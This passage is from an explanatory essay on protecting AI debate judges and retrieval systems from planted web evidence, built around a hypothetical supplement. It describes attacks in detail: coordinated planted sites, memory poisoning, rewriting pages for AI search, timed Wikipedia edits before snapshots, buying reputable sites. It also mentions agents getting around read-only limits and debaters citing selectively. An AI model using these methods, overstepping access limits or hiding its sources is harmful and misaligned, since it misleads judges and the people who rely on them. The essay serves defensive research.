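Belcarin's maker could avoid leaving such clues. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when sites copy from a good source. If a dozen planted sites copy accurate health articles and add the false claim about Belcarin, they have only one mistake in common, and the software may not identify it as a mistake. Shared ownership might then be better evidence than shared text, although it takes more work to establish.

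An AI judge could also learn to discount repetition. Schuster and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 4B, one of the models that repetition had swayed. They recorded its answers when two conflicting tables each appeared once, then trained a copy to give the same answers when one table appeared twice.

This, together with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction, from 45.9 points to 9.6, was in conflicts between a government agency and a statement with no source, where the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. In conflicts between the agency and social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1, so repeating a user's statement was no longer enough, on average, to reverse the preference.

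The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, yet what the model learned carried over to other types of source. But the copies were identical, whereas an attacker can have AI reword each one. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their simple setting, though it would be harder in a real collection.

### Where the weights come from

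Experts can rate sources by hand, as NewsGuard does for news sites. This is slow, but a person can investigate who owns a site and whether it corrects its errors. A faster method is to rate whole types of source. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) scored peer-reviewed papers at 0.95, government pages at 0.90, blogs at 0.50 and AI-generated pages at 0.30. They chose these numbers by judgment and did not test them against an independent measure of credibility.

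Google's PageRank algorithm weights pages automatically, using the links between them. A page scores higher when other high-scoring pages link to it. The score measures prominence, which is only loosely related to accuracy, and a page's maker can raise it by building or buying links.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google proposed scoring sites by the accuracy of their facts instead. Their system extracts factual statements from a site and estimates how many are correct, allowing for its own extraction errors. They used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score 119 million pages. An accurate site can score well even if few others link to it. But a site's accuracy on other facts is only indirect evidence of whether it is right about Belcarin, especially if it has a reason to lie about it.

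A source's weight can also depend on how often it agrees with other sources or on how an AI model rates it. Researchers have tested both methods in more detail.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate each source's reliability without any human fact-checking. Their method extends one that Li and Yu (2014) developed in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* for paid online workers, some of whom answer at random. It works like this:

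1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. A language model answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents. If a source has nothing relevant, its answer is "I don't know."
3. The sources vote on each question, and the answer with the most weight wins.
4. Each source's reliability becomes the share of its answers that matched the winners, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer.
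5. The system calculates new weights and repeats the vote until they settle.

To answer a new question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source and stops when it has found four with relevant information. It gives each source a weight of N × r − 1 instead of using the log-odds rule. Here r is the source's reliability and N is the number of different answers the sources could give. For a yes-or-no question, a source with reliability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with reliability 0.6 gets 0.2, so five copies would again outweigh the hospital.

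The researchers tested the method on three real sources. For one politician, it estimated that 17.5% of the checked claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For a second politician, the figures were 53.9% and 60.6%. For an account on X that posts breaking news, they were 66.0% and 73.8%, and the system judged individual posts less accurately, because few other sources had covered such recent events. (PolitiFact checks claims that seem to need it, so these percentages don't describe everything the politicians say.)

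In a simulation with nine sources, the method performed well even when as many as seven were wrong 90% of the time. A minority of good sources can win the first vote only if the bad ones tend to give different wrong answers. If seven sites each give a different wrong year for an event, two sites that give the right year win two votes to one.

Coordinated sites would not split their votes in this way. Suppose five planted sites give the same false answer to every test question, and four honest sites give the true one. The planted sites win every vote five to four, so after one round they are rated 100% reliable and the honest sites 0%. On yes-or-no questions, the honest sites then have a weight of −1, so their votes for the true answer count against it, and further rounds give the same result.

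On a yes-or-no question such as whether Belcarin works, bad sites don't need to coordinate, because there is only one wrong answer. They still have to outnumber the honest sites that answer the test questions, which would be difficult if the questions are about well-covered news. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialized topics, where there is little to compare a source with.

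### How well AI models judge authority

An AI judge could rate the sources itself. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gave five open-weight models the names of 10,000 websites and compared their ratings with PageRank scores from 0 to 9. The best correlation was about 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When two sites were more than five levels apart, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, almost always picked the one with the higher PageRank score. When they were less than two levels apart, it did so 37% of the time.

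Seeing text from the pages raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these close pairs to 73%. But when the model rated a whole list of sites, adding text lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model paid attention to style rather than authority. This would favor Belcarin's maker, which controls every word on its site. The maker also chooses the site's name, though it couldn't register one ending in .gov, which the models associated with high authority.

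The models' ratings were still useful for answering questions. The researchers wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and found ten web pages for each, mixing sites with high and low PageRank. Given all ten pages, the five models answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly, hardly better than guessing. When each model used only the page whose source it had rated highest, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Choosing the most relevant page instead reduced accuracy for four of the five models.

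*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Its system splits an answer into separate claims, checks whether some web pages support each claim while others contradict it, and asks the model to answer again in light of the conflicts. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When a model also rated the trustworthiness of each page beforehand, accuracy reached 85.19%, a further gain of only one or two right answers on a test of roughly 800 questions.

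Differences in how the two experiments selected pages may explain the gap. Yao and colleagues ensured that each question had pages from both prominent and obscure sites, then removed most of the pages. Liu and colleagues used the top ten Google results, which may have differed less in quality. They also describe their test of trust ratings as preliminary.

One example shows why rating pages by how authoritative they seem can fail. A model correctly answered that chewing gum is not illegal in Singapore, where the law bans only importing and selling it. After the system flagged a conflict between the pages, the model changed its answer because "multiple authoritative documents" said that chewing it was illegal too.

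### Using weights to rank search results

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their weights on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false or misleading medical claims written to match the test questions. For each question, the search tool multiplied a document's similarity to the question by the weight of its source type:

score = similarity × source weight

An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, so it ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.5, which scores 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But across ten questions, the number of misleading documents in the 50 top-five places fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose for two questions.

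The researchers suggest that the weights sometimes also pushed down harmless blogs and forum posts, which left room for misleading documents. Weights can remove a planted page from the top results only if enough better pages exist to replace it, and a search about Belcarin may not find any.

The misleading documents also carried honest labels identifying them as AI-generated or user-generated. If the maker's page passed as a peer-reviewed paper, its score would rise from 0.27 to 0.86. When the researchers gave misleading documents false labels of this kind in a further test, the documents were harder to keep out.

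Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested source weighting on an AI agent's memory, a searchable record of past conversations. A language model wrote 360 plain false statements, about 1.2% of the record, worded to match 120 questions. With no defense, the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system labeled each memory by how it had arrived, regardless of whether it was true. The user's messages counted as trusted and text from the web as untrusted.

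This system adds trust to similarity instead of multiplying them. An untrusted memory therefore outranks a trusted one if:

advantage in similarity > trust weight × difference in trust ÷ similarity weight

The difference in trust was 0.7, so the threshold under the product's original settings was 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. This exceeded the threshold, so the defense did almost nothing. Karunanidhi, who was testing his own company's product, then changed the settings to raise the threshold to 0.544.

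| Contents of the memory | No trust weighting | Original settings | Stronger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False statements and some harmless material untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the right answers untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The stronger settings helped against the attack, but they also hid every untrusted memory that contained a correct answer. Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would have worked, since any weight strong enough to stop the false statements would also exclude useful untrusted material. The 70% result also overstates how well trust weighting works, because the harmless untrusted material contained no answers, so hiding it only removed distractions.

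Weighting search results strongly by source reliability poses a serious problem for debate. If the only honest account of Belcarin is a doctor's post on a small forum, the weighting could remove it from the results without either debater knowing it existed.

### Spending a good reputation on one lie

A source can get a high weight by being mostly accurate, and its operators can then use that weight to promote a falsehood. The imitation encyclopedia that Russia's Social Design Agency planned for Germany would have had at most 0.6% of its pages altered in a year. If everything else on it were accurate, r would be 0.994 and the log-odds weight would be 5.11, more than the combined weight of two hospitals with r = 0.9.

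Counting no source as more than 90% reliable would help, because a single site could then at most tie with the hospital. The judge could also give less weight to a source on subjects where the source has a known financial interest. Taking away a site's good score after it is caught lying would help less. If approval from the online marketplace is worth $1 million to Belcarin's maker, the company can afford to sacrifice a site to get it.

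Scores can also be out of date. Hwang and colleagues calculate theirs in advance and update them periodically, and they warn that somebody could hack a reliable account and publish false information before the next update. The maker could exploit the same delay legally by buying a respected health site. Frequent updates shorten the delay but can't eliminate it, whereas an opponent in a debate can point out a change of owner the day it happens.

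### Topics, newcomers and official mistakes

A newspaper may report accurately on elections and carelessly on dietary supplements. Separate weights for each topic would account for this, but each weight would then rest on fewer checks. A source that is right 90% of the time will usually score between 86% and 94% on 200 checks. If those checks cover 20 topics, its score on any one of them could easily be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

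New and local sources may have no record. Yao and colleagues give the example of a respected academic blog that has a lower PageRank than a general news site, although its writers know more about the subject. They also found that some official websites score poorly because few other sites link to them. If a small clinic ran the only proper trial of Belcarin, its page might rank below a dozen review sites.

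An unknown source should start near zero on the log-odds scale, not below it, because a lack of information about a source isn't evidence that it's unreliable. A weight is useful mainly when the judge can't examine how a source reached its conclusion. If an unknown clinic has published its methods and results, the judge can examine those directly, so the clinic's lack of a reputation should matter much less.

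Official bodies can be wrong too. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture them and that members of marginalized groups are sometimes more credible than the official view. They argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. The log-odds rule can allow for official errors, because a health agency with a reliability of 0.9 is wrong one time in ten and enough independent evidence can outweigh it. But the rule can't correct the agency's mistake if it counts everyone who repeats that mistake as a separate source.

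### Choosing the raters

Whoever chooses the source raters may have an interest in the result. For example, the online marketplace earns money when Belcarin sells, so it might prefer raters who are generous to supplement sites.

Even honest raters can distort the weights. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies judges who estimate an expert's reliability from how often they expect to agree with the expert. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time. The rater will agree with a source at 0.9 when both are right or both are wrong:

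0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The rater therefore gives the hospital a weight of 1.05 instead of 2.20. For a review site with a reliability of 0.6, agreement is 0.56 and the weight is 0.24. Five copies are now enough to outweigh the hospital, instead of six. A rater who is right only half the time would give every source a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong about supplements would give the hospital a negative weight.

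Developers can test raters on questions with known answers, and use several raters with different views and employers. They can also publish the reasons for each rating, so that a source's publisher or a debater can challenge the rating. But if all the raters share a false belief, they will mark down the sources that could correct it.

### Hiding sources or showing their weights

A search tool that hides low-weight sources protects the judge from repeated claims and impressive-looking pages, and the honest debater doesn't have to use any words attacking them. But if the tool hides a reliable source by mistake, nobody can see the mistake to correct it. An exclusion list has the same problem in a more extreme form.

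Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many search results can come from untrusted sources, though he hasn't built such a system. If untrusted sources could fill at most two of ten places, planted pages could not crowd out everything else, and the doctor's forum post would have a chance to appear. This would probably work better for an AI system that weighs all its results together than for a debate, because the debater for Belcarin needs only one planted page to quote.

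A judge who is shown the weights may pay little attention to them, and a dishonest debater can dispute the weight of every good source. Still, showing the weights seems better suited to debate, because it gives the opponent a chance to correct any that are wrong.

Suppose a site that supports Belcarin has a record of 95%, and so a weight of 2.94 against the hospital's 2.20. A judge who accepts both weights should give the supplement a 68% chance of working. The honest debater then shows that the maker bought the site last month, so its good record belongs to the previous owner. If the judge reduces the site's weight to zero, the chance falls to 10%. If the search tool had used the same outdated weight without disclosing it, it might have ranked the maker's new site above the hospital, and neither the judge nor the honest debater would have known why.

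## Restricting, freezing and screening the pages available

Source weights leave a doubtful page in the debate for the judge to discount. A developer can also try to keep the page out by blocking certain sites, filtering out suspicious text, or limiting the debaters to pages saved before anybody knew the question.

### Lists of excluded sites

An exclusion list names sites that the search tool must never return. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude Sonnet 5, using GDI's questions about data voids. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of 34 answers. With it, they appeared behind one of the 34 matching answers.

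Claude's conclusions didn't clearly change. Its answers agreed with the claim in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, a sample GDI considers too small to show a difference. It is also too small to rule out a useful effect, since a list that cut agreement by a third could easily go unnoticed among 34 answers.

A claim can survive the removal of its source because other sites have already copied it. The claim about the village of Volnoye came from the Russian Ministry of Defense, so any unlisted site that reported the ministry's statement would still carry it. The source can also move to another domain. Several European internet providers block rt.com, the main site of the Russian state broadcaster RT, but DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that another domain RT registered in March 2022 still worked throughout the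 EU. RT's mirror sites use the same internet addresses as rt.com, so blocking those addresses could stop them. The aggregator sites described by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) would be harder to catch because they pass RT's material through fake news websites.

Removing a site also does not fill the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues blame for such citations. It leaves the model with fewer pages to read and still none that refutes the claim.

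Lists might work better in debate than in GDI's test, because a debater that must cite a source needs a page to cite, while a chatbot can repeat a claim without one. But the list would have to be nearly complete. If Belcarin's maker has planted 40 pages and the list catches 95% of them, two are left, and the debater needs only one. New sites are also quick to set up, as the imitation local newspapers showed.

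Even a legally binding blocklist may not keep the listed outlets out of AI search. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

### Who makes the list

GDI recommends exclusion lists and used to license one, the Dynamic Exclusion List, to advertising companies and platforms. It had apparently stopped by November 2025, when its website said that it "no longer" provided risk ratings or exclusion lists, according to Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating whether advertisers used such lists to coordinate boycotts. GDI still has an interest in the subject. In *Giving Advertisers Choice is Free Market Capitalism,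 not Censorship*, its co-founder Melford (2026) argues that independent assessments of content must become an essential part of the AI economy.

The old list shows what can go wrong. Sayers (2024), writing in the online magazine UnHerd, objects that GDI put the magazine on the list for "anti-LGBTQI+ narratives" and cited, among other things, its articles by the philosopher Kathleen Stock. UnHerd is not a neutral source on this, but the quoted reason concerns the magazine's opinions more than its factual accuracy. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, reported that GDI didn't seem to share its ratings with publishers and that its appeals process was unclear.

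A blocklist for debates should exclude sites only for a narrow offence, such as inventing sources or hiding who owns the site, because excluding sites for their opinions could decide some debates in advance. The list's maker should publish the evidence for each entry.

### Blocking pages that anyone can edit

A developer can block Reddit, Wikipedia and similar sites without judging any particular page. Zhang and colleagues tested this defense against WARP, their attack through user-generated content. They blocked eight such sites and ran Co-STORM, one of their research agents, on all 176 questions with and without the block.

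The agent had been retrieving 12.5 pages per question on average, about 2.1 of them from the blocked sites. It didn't search for replacements, so its reports used fewer sources. An AI grader scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

The paper's abstract describes this as degrading the reports, which seems strong for a drop of 0.04. But Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score measures what readers lose. They think it mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and a model can write a fluent, well-organized report without any first-hand accounts. Suppose 30 people on a forum say that Belcarin gave them a rash, and no doctor has written about it. A report that leaves out the rash could still get a high grade for coverage if the grader doesn't know about it.

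The block stops comments and edits on the eight sites, including any that a debater adds. It does not cover the maker's own pages or any other site that accepts posts.

### Filters for unnatural text

A filter can examine each passage instead of blocking a whole site. One common type measures perplexity, which is how improbable the words of a text are according to a language model. Some early attacks searched automatically for strings of characters that would fool a model. The results were often gibberish with very high perplexity, so they were easy to filter out.

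Planted text written by a language model reads smoothly. Zhang and colleagues tested three detection methods on 300 genuine snippets from user-generated pages and 300 with planted text added. The methods had AUROC scores between 0.62 and 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the share of random pairs, one genuine and one planted, that a method puts in the right order.

Even these weak scores required treating natural text as suspicious, because the planted snippets were more fluent than the genuine ones. An ordinary filter, which discards the less natural text, would get only about 32% to 38% of the pairs right. It would discard a real customer's misspelled comment and keep an advertisement. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much, because it would discard well-written hospital pages.

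All three methods relied on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and newer detectors may do better. A capable language model could also read each passage and look for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening every page this way would increase the number of model calls their agents make by 33% to 61%, but they didn't measure how many planted passages it would catch. Screening only the pages cited in a debate could reduce the number of extra calls.

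Checking the finished report doesn't help either. Reports with planted text were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other, because one added recommendation changes very little in a long report.

### A defense against pages rewritten for AI search

A more successful defense looks for pages written in the style of generative engine optimization (GEO). Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, gave five recent language models questions, each with ten candidate web pages. One page in each set had been rewritten using one of seven GEO methods, and the attack succeeded if the model used that page to support its answer.

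Their system, GEO Defender, has two parts. The first re-ranks the ten pages before the model sees the top five. The researchers trained it to rank the original page and another relevant page above the rewritten version of the original. They also trained it to keep the honest pages in roughly their previous order. The second part is written advice on using sources, which the model answering the question reads along with the pages. A language model compiles this advice by comparing answers that resisted the attack with answers that didn't.

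| Defense | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

These are averages over the five models. The last column shows the use of honest pages as a percentage of their use when none of the ten pages had been rewritten. The fixed warning made models more reluctant to use any page, especially GPT-5.5, whose use of honest pages fell from 90% to 72%. GEO Defender raised the average, mainly because of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, but GPT-5.5's figure fell from 90% to 87%.

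With only 36 training examples, GEO Defender also worked on four GEO methods that weren't in its training data. This is a strong result, but the defense doesn't protect against false claims. The rewritten pages in the experiment kept the facts of the originals, so GEO Defender learned to recognize a writing style. It might let through a plainly written false claim about Belcarin and demote an accurate hospital page that a marketing consultant had polished.

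The system seems to do more than cancel the advantage that pages gained from rewriting, and may even penalize them. If every answer used just one of its ten pages, an average page would appear in 10% of answers, but the rewritten pages appeared in 6.2%.

In a debate, the written advice wouldn't stop a debater from deliberately citing a bad page, though it could go to the judge. The re-ranking would help only if the debater couldn't request the next five results.

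### Snapshots taken before the question is known

The developer can also freeze the corpus by saving a dated copy of many pages, called a snapshot, and letting the debaters search only that. Unlike the earlier controls, this doesn't rely on recognizing bad pages, because the developer takes the snapshot before anyone has a reason to plant one for a particular debate.

Researchers already test agents on fixed collections of pages to make the tests repeatable. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced live search with a fixed, curated collection to compare research agents fairly. *UniACE* (2026) also uses stored pages and a local search engine, because when live pages change, move or disappear, nobody can trace how an agent reached its answer.

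It might seem easier to search the live web and ask for older pages only, but a search engine's date filter is a poor substitute. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took about 390 forecasting questions and searched for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important later information. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% and 55%. (An AI model did the scoring, and agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample.)

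Some of these pages had changed since publication. For example, a database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. In other cases the article was old but a sidebar showed new headlines, or the page gave a false date for its last update. Belcarin's maker could use any of these methods, for instance by adding a newly invented trial to a blog post from 2019.

The search ranking needs freezing too. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system that returned only stored pages but ranked them with live Google search. If a debate used such a system, someone who learned the question could raise an old page's rank by building links to it, without changing the stored copy.

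Attackers can also target the snapshot itself. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two such attacks on training datasets. In the first, an attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the copy includes the edit even if volunteers soon remove it. In the second, an attacker buys an expired domain listed in a dataset that stores only web addresses, then changes the content there.

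Saving the full text prevents the second attack, and an unpredictable schedule weakens the first. If volunteers remove a false edit after two days, and the developer takes one snapshot at a random time each month, a single edit has about a 7% chance (2 ÷ 30) of being captured, whereas an attacker who knows when the snapshot will be taken is almost certain to succeed. The developer could also save only wiki text that has been on the page for at least a month.

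To prove that nobody altered the snapshot afterwards, the developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files do. *LENS* (2026) uses checksums to confirm that every system in its comparison searched identical collections. A checksum can't show that the developer collected the right pages.

### What a snapshot loses

A snapshot from January can't contain a safety recall from March. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) deals with a similar problem by combining an archive with the live web. If an agent asks for ten results, five come from the archive and up to five from the live web. The system removes live pages found to contain information from after the cutoff date and doesn't replace them. If a page is found in both places, only the archived version appears.

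A debate would need the opposite check, since it should include recent pages but not recently planted ones, and a page's date can't distinguish the two. The fixed shares are still useful, because Belcarin's maker can't take the archive's five places, however many pages it publishes this week.

Snapshots also miss pages that a crawler can't reach. *WebAnything* (2026) reports that visiting 12 pages on five well-known sites without logging in produced usable versions of only four. The others returned errors, access checks, or login and public landing pages. Much of the best evidence about a supplement may be behind journal paywalls, while the people selling it want everyone to read their pages.

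### Read-only access, saved copies and a search log

A debater with read-only access can fetch pages but not submit forms, post comments or edit wikis. This is meant to stop debaters from creating their own evidence, though some agents have apparently got around such limits. It's safer to give debaters a copy of the web with no outside connection. *WebAnything* similarly runs its copied sites with external network access disabled.

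When a debate uses live pages, the software can save a full copy of each cited page as soon as a debater opens it. The judge and the opponent can then see what the debater saw, even if the site's owner later edits or deletes the page. The copy also includes the small print that a short quotation leaves out.

A search log records what each debater looked for and found. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of AI search on images, records the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results. A debate's log should also include every page the debater opened, because citations can omit sources the debater used. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

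If the debaters share their search logs, the opponent can expose selective citation. The debater for Belcarin could respond by searching less and never using the word "trial" in a query. The opponent would then have to run a search with that word and use its own log to show the results.

| Control | Debater that writes its own evidence | Outsider who learns the question | Page planted years earlier | Recent events |
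|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from before the question | Stops it | Stops new pages | No protection | Missing |
| Read-only access | Stops it, if the debater can't get around it | No protection | No protection | Available |
| Saved copies of cited pages | Preserves the evidence | Reveals later edits | Preserves the evidence | Available |
| Shared search log | Can reveal it | Reveals selective citation | Reveals selective citation | Available |

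None of the four keeps out an old planted page. For that, a debate still depends on lists, screening and the opponent.

### A combined set-up for the Belcarin debate

The online marketplace that uses debates to approve health claims could combine these controls as follows:

1. Once a month, at a random time, it saves a large collection of health pages with its own search index, and publishes a checksum. From wikis and forums, it saves only text that has stood for a month, labeled as user-generated.
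2. It removes sites that an independent body has caught inventing sources or hiding their owners. It publishes the evidence and lets the sites appeal.
3. When Belcarin's maker applies for approval, the debate uses a snapshot from a year before the application.
4. The debaters search this copy with no connection to the outside world, and both sides and the judge can read the full search log.
5. Each side can submit two newer pages. The marketplace saves them, labels them as newer than the snapshot, and gives the other side an extra turn to answer.
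6. The judge can decide that the evidence is insufficient, in which case the maker can't advertise the claim.

The debater for Belcarin can no longer add a successful trial to a wiki halfway through the debate. If the maker publishes 500 pages after applying, at most two can reach the judge. If the hospital published its trial last month, the honest debater can submit it as one of its two newer pages. If nobody has tested Belcarin, the sixth rule means the honest debater doesn't have to find a refutation. That rule would also keep out some supplements that work, whose makers would have to pay for a trial.

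Nobody seems to have tested a combination like this, and several attacks would remain. The maker chooses when to apply, so it can plant its pages and then wait more than a year. If approval is worth $1 million, many companies would accept the delay. The maker could also buy a respected health site before the snapshot, or use its two newer pages to describe an invented trial. A competitor could do the same to make Belcarin look dangerous.

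The marketplace earns money when Belcarin sells, so it might deliberately leave the hospital's site out of the collection, and the checksum would still match. An outside body could run the snapshots instead, or the honest debater's side could be allowed to name missing sites.

Isolating debaters to stop them from planting evidence also stops them from making inquiries. If an old page describes a Belcarin trial at a real hospital, the quickest way to expose a fabrication might be to write to the hospital, but a debater with no outside connection can't do that. A member of the marketplace's staff would have to send the question, and the debate would have to wait for the reply.
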